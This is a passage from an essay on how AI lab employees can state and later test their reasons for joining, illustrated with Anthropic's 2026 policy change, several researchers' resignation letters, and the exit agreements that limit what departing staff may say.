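| "The lab listens to its safety researchers" | Within a year, it will have delayed or changed a release because of something they found | Employees, and outsiders if the lab publishes it |
| "The lab has promised to limit what it builds" | The promise is still in its published policy | Anyone |
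| "Someone less careful would take the job" | None | Nobody |

The last reason may be true, but nothing she sees at the lab is likely to disprove it. She should say so in her statement, because otherwise she can fall back on this reason whenever another one fails.

Then she sets dates to review her reasons, perhaps six months and a year after starting. If a date falls in the weeks just before a block of shares becomes hers, when leaving would cost the most, she should move the review to soon afterwards. If an event contradicts one of her claims, she should hold an extra review within 30 days, because without a deadline she can always wait for things to settle down.

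Yao's experience shows how easy this is to put off. Shortly after joining Anthropic in October 2024, he planned a short note, mostly for himself, about why he had left physics for AI. The work was intense, and he didn't find time to write the note until the following September, after he had resigned.

At each review, she rereads the original statement and marks every claim as true, false or unclear, citing her evidence. She then asks whether she would accept the job if the lab offered it to her for the first time today. In their summary, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti recommend focusing on future outcomes in this way and seeking outside opinions.

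She also names a reader who may ask about her reasons at any time and may say publicly whether she answered. One of the people who read her memo would be a good choice, since he knows what she thought before she joined. He should help decide whether an event has contradicted one of her claims.

A study of bank lending suggests why the engineer shouldn't be the only judge. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and changing the decision-maker each reduced escalation of commitment in commercial lending. But some lenders who faced these interventions resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating and committed further to that borrower. The engineer has a similar incentive to mark a claim "unclear" if marking it "false" means an awkward conversation.

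When a claim fails or a condition changes, she publishes a dated amendment under the original statement and leaves the original unchanged. In the amendment, she says which reason has failed and whether she is staying. If she is staying for a different reason, she also says whether that reason was in her memo. The warning sign in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test for rationalization is a new reason that supports the same conclusion and appears just as the old one fails.

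### A test case from February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

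Suppose that a researcher called Omar had joined Anthropic in 2024 and published this:

> I am joining Anthropic because it has promised to pause if it can't make its models safe enough. If it withdraws that promise, I will decide within 30 days whether to leave, and I will say publicly what I decided.

On 24 February, his main reason stopped being true. He can't call the change a detail, or say that he really joined for the computing power, without contradicting what he wrote. He also has a deadline of 26 March.

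Two other conditions he might have written would have settled less:

- *"I will reconsider if Anthropic weakens its safety policy."* He could argue about this for months. Anthropic built the new policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, and somebody could claim that these are worth more than the pledge.
- *"I will leave if Anthropic trains a model without adequate safeguards."* The new policy doesn't meet this condition by itself. Omar would need evidence about a particular model, and he might not be able to publish it.

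The condition he did write is easy to check because it concerns a published text. For the same reason, it may miss what the company does, which he cares about most.

It also leaves open whether he should go. One explanation, implied by the exception for competitors, is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and everyone is worse off. If that is right, the pledge may have been a mistake, and withdrawing it could be an honest correction.

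Omar can ask what had changed since Anthropic made the pledge. The company already had rivals then, so competition alone would not be a change. He would want a more specific explanation, such as that rivals had caught up or that governments had failed to impose limits on everybody. He can also ask whether he would have accepted the same explanation from OpenAI.

He has a particular reason to be careful about blaming competitors when the lab breaks a promise. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe a study in which people cut back when a plan's prospects were bleak, but kept investing heavily when they could blame the failure on an outside cause and had some hope of recovering their losses. Competitors are an outside cause that a lab employee can blame for almost any broken promise, including the ones competitors really did make impossible to keep.

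*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how that reasoning can develop. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He argues that if you think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He counts the removal of the pledge as one of these compromises.

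But he also credits Anthropic with sacrifices it later made on its own. It brought in external evaluators, delayed its next big training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. If Omar mainly wanted to know whether the company would ever give up speed for safety, he now has evidence, unavailable in March, that it sometimes will.

He might have published this amendment:

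> 20 March 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the promise I cited as my main reason for joining, so please don't join because of what I wrote. I am staying for now because of my team's research, which was the second reason in my memo. I will leave at the end of September unless the company has by then delayed a model for safety reasons while a rival was close behind.

Omar could just as consistently have written that he was leaving. He has decided to stay and said what would reverse that, so one six-month extension seems fair, though a critic might object that he promised to decide and has instead put it off. If the second condition fails and he writes a third in September, his reader should tell him that the conditions aren't affecting his decision.

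### What people wrote when they left

Defensive bolstering is as likely in a departure letter as in a joining statement, because the writer has also just made a large decision and has to explain it, often to former colleagues who chose to stay. Departure letters are therefore a weaker check on the reasons people gave for joining than they seem.

Yao gave one definite reason for leaving Anthropic, which he said made up about 40% of his decision. He strongly disagreed with its statements about China, particularly a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most people at the company would disagree with the phrase too. Readers can look up the announcement, so this part of his account is unusually easy to check. He still recommended Anthropic to physicists who wanted to start in AI.

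Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his resignation letter in February 2026 (in *Why I Left Anthropic*, under the name mrinank). He said he had achieved what he wanted there, and had repeatedly seen in himself, the company and society how hard it is to let values govern actions. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, read the letter as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, which goes further than the letter itself. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma's last day was 9 February, two weeks before the new policy took effect, and his letter doesn't mention the pledge.

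Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race.

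In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the corners it would have to cut later. His warning about Anthropic was therefore largely a prediction rather than testimony about misconduct.

He also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He kept his shares in OpenAI, a direct rival, but he criticised OpenAI as well, so those shares don't explain much of what he wrote.

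Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* about two weeks after leaving the team (Benton, 2026). He says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. He blames competition across the industry and says that if Anthropic's incidents have been less severe than OpenAI's, this is partly luck. He argues that the public needs independent checks on the labs. He was about to join METR, which carries out such checks, so his letter is also a statement of his reasons for joining, with the usual weakness that the author is recommending what he has just chosen. He doesn't say why he joined Anthropic, so readers can't tell which of his beliefs changed.

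Zarkesh comes closest to revising a stated reason. He joined largely because he believed Anthropic's people understood the risks of AI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He still thinks they are sincere, but he was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that might put it behind.

| Who | Left Anthropic | Why he had joined | Main reason for leaving | What he did next |
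| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yao | September 2025 | More opportunity for young researchers in AI than in physics | Statements about China; most of the rest confidential | Google DeepMind |
| Sharma | February 2026 | To contribute to AI safety | Values hard to live by; other work he wanted to do | A period of silence, then writing |
| Benton | Around the end of August 2026 | Not stated | The race between labs and the lack of outside checks | METR |
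| Coxon, as Axios and Nolan report | September 2026 | Not reported | The race between labs | Not reported |
| Zarkesh | Around August 2026 | Trust that its people would take costly action for safety | Doubt that the world is better off with Anthropic | Conversations across the industry |

Yao, Sharma and Benton don't mention any condition for leaving that they had set when they joined, and Zarkesh describes doubts that grew gradually. A written condition might have led some of them to leave earlier or given them a reason to stay.

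Zarkesh writes that even while he was questioning Anthropic's effect on the world, he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left. He had been among intelligent, well-meaning people who shared many of his biases, and he found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have done harm.

The same suspicion applies to his current views. After he resigned, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more convinced of some of the reservations that had led him to leave. He may be seeing more clearly from a distance, but someone who had given up a good job and wanted to feel right about it would probably also become more convinced, especially if he now spent his time with people who had never worked at Anthropic. The credit he gives the company counts a little against the second explanation, but a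 dated note from his last months there would be much better evidence.

Agreeing about the danger doesn't settle whether to leave. Nolan reports that two people still working at Anthropic publicly supported some of Coxon's claims. One, Evan Hubinger, was already pessimistic in his 2023 post about joining. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and says that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. Benton says many safety researchers feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

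### What a later account may have to leave out

Some letters are vague because a contract limits what the writer can disclose. In a footnote, Sharma says that he wrote in more detail about the pressures at Anthropic in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk worlds and one on internal transparency. He would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it. The documents may contain some of the specifics that Landymore found lacking.

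A confidentiality agreement restricts what a former employee may reveal, while a non-disparagement agreement can stop her criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from it. This followed press reports that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

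Those announcements are more than two years old, and a company can revise its policy on exit terms just as it can revise a pledge to pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it doesn't give them a general right to publish what they know.

Benton, Coxon and Zarkesh all criticised Anthropic openly in 2026, so leaving the company evidently doesn't silence everyone. No one can tell from their letters how many others have stayed quiet because of something they signed.

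Before she accepts an offer, the engineer can ask the lab for its exit terms in writing, and whether her shares depend on them. She can also ask whether she would be allowed to say publicly that one of her reasons had failed without saying how she knew. Where possible, she should base her conditions on public facts, such as the text of a policy. For conditions that depend on confidential evidence, she may need a second reader inside the lab who can see it. He shouldn't replace the outside reader, because he may share her biases, as Zarkesh's colleagues shared his. If she leaves and can't explain why, she can still say roughly how much of her reasoning is missing, as Yao did.
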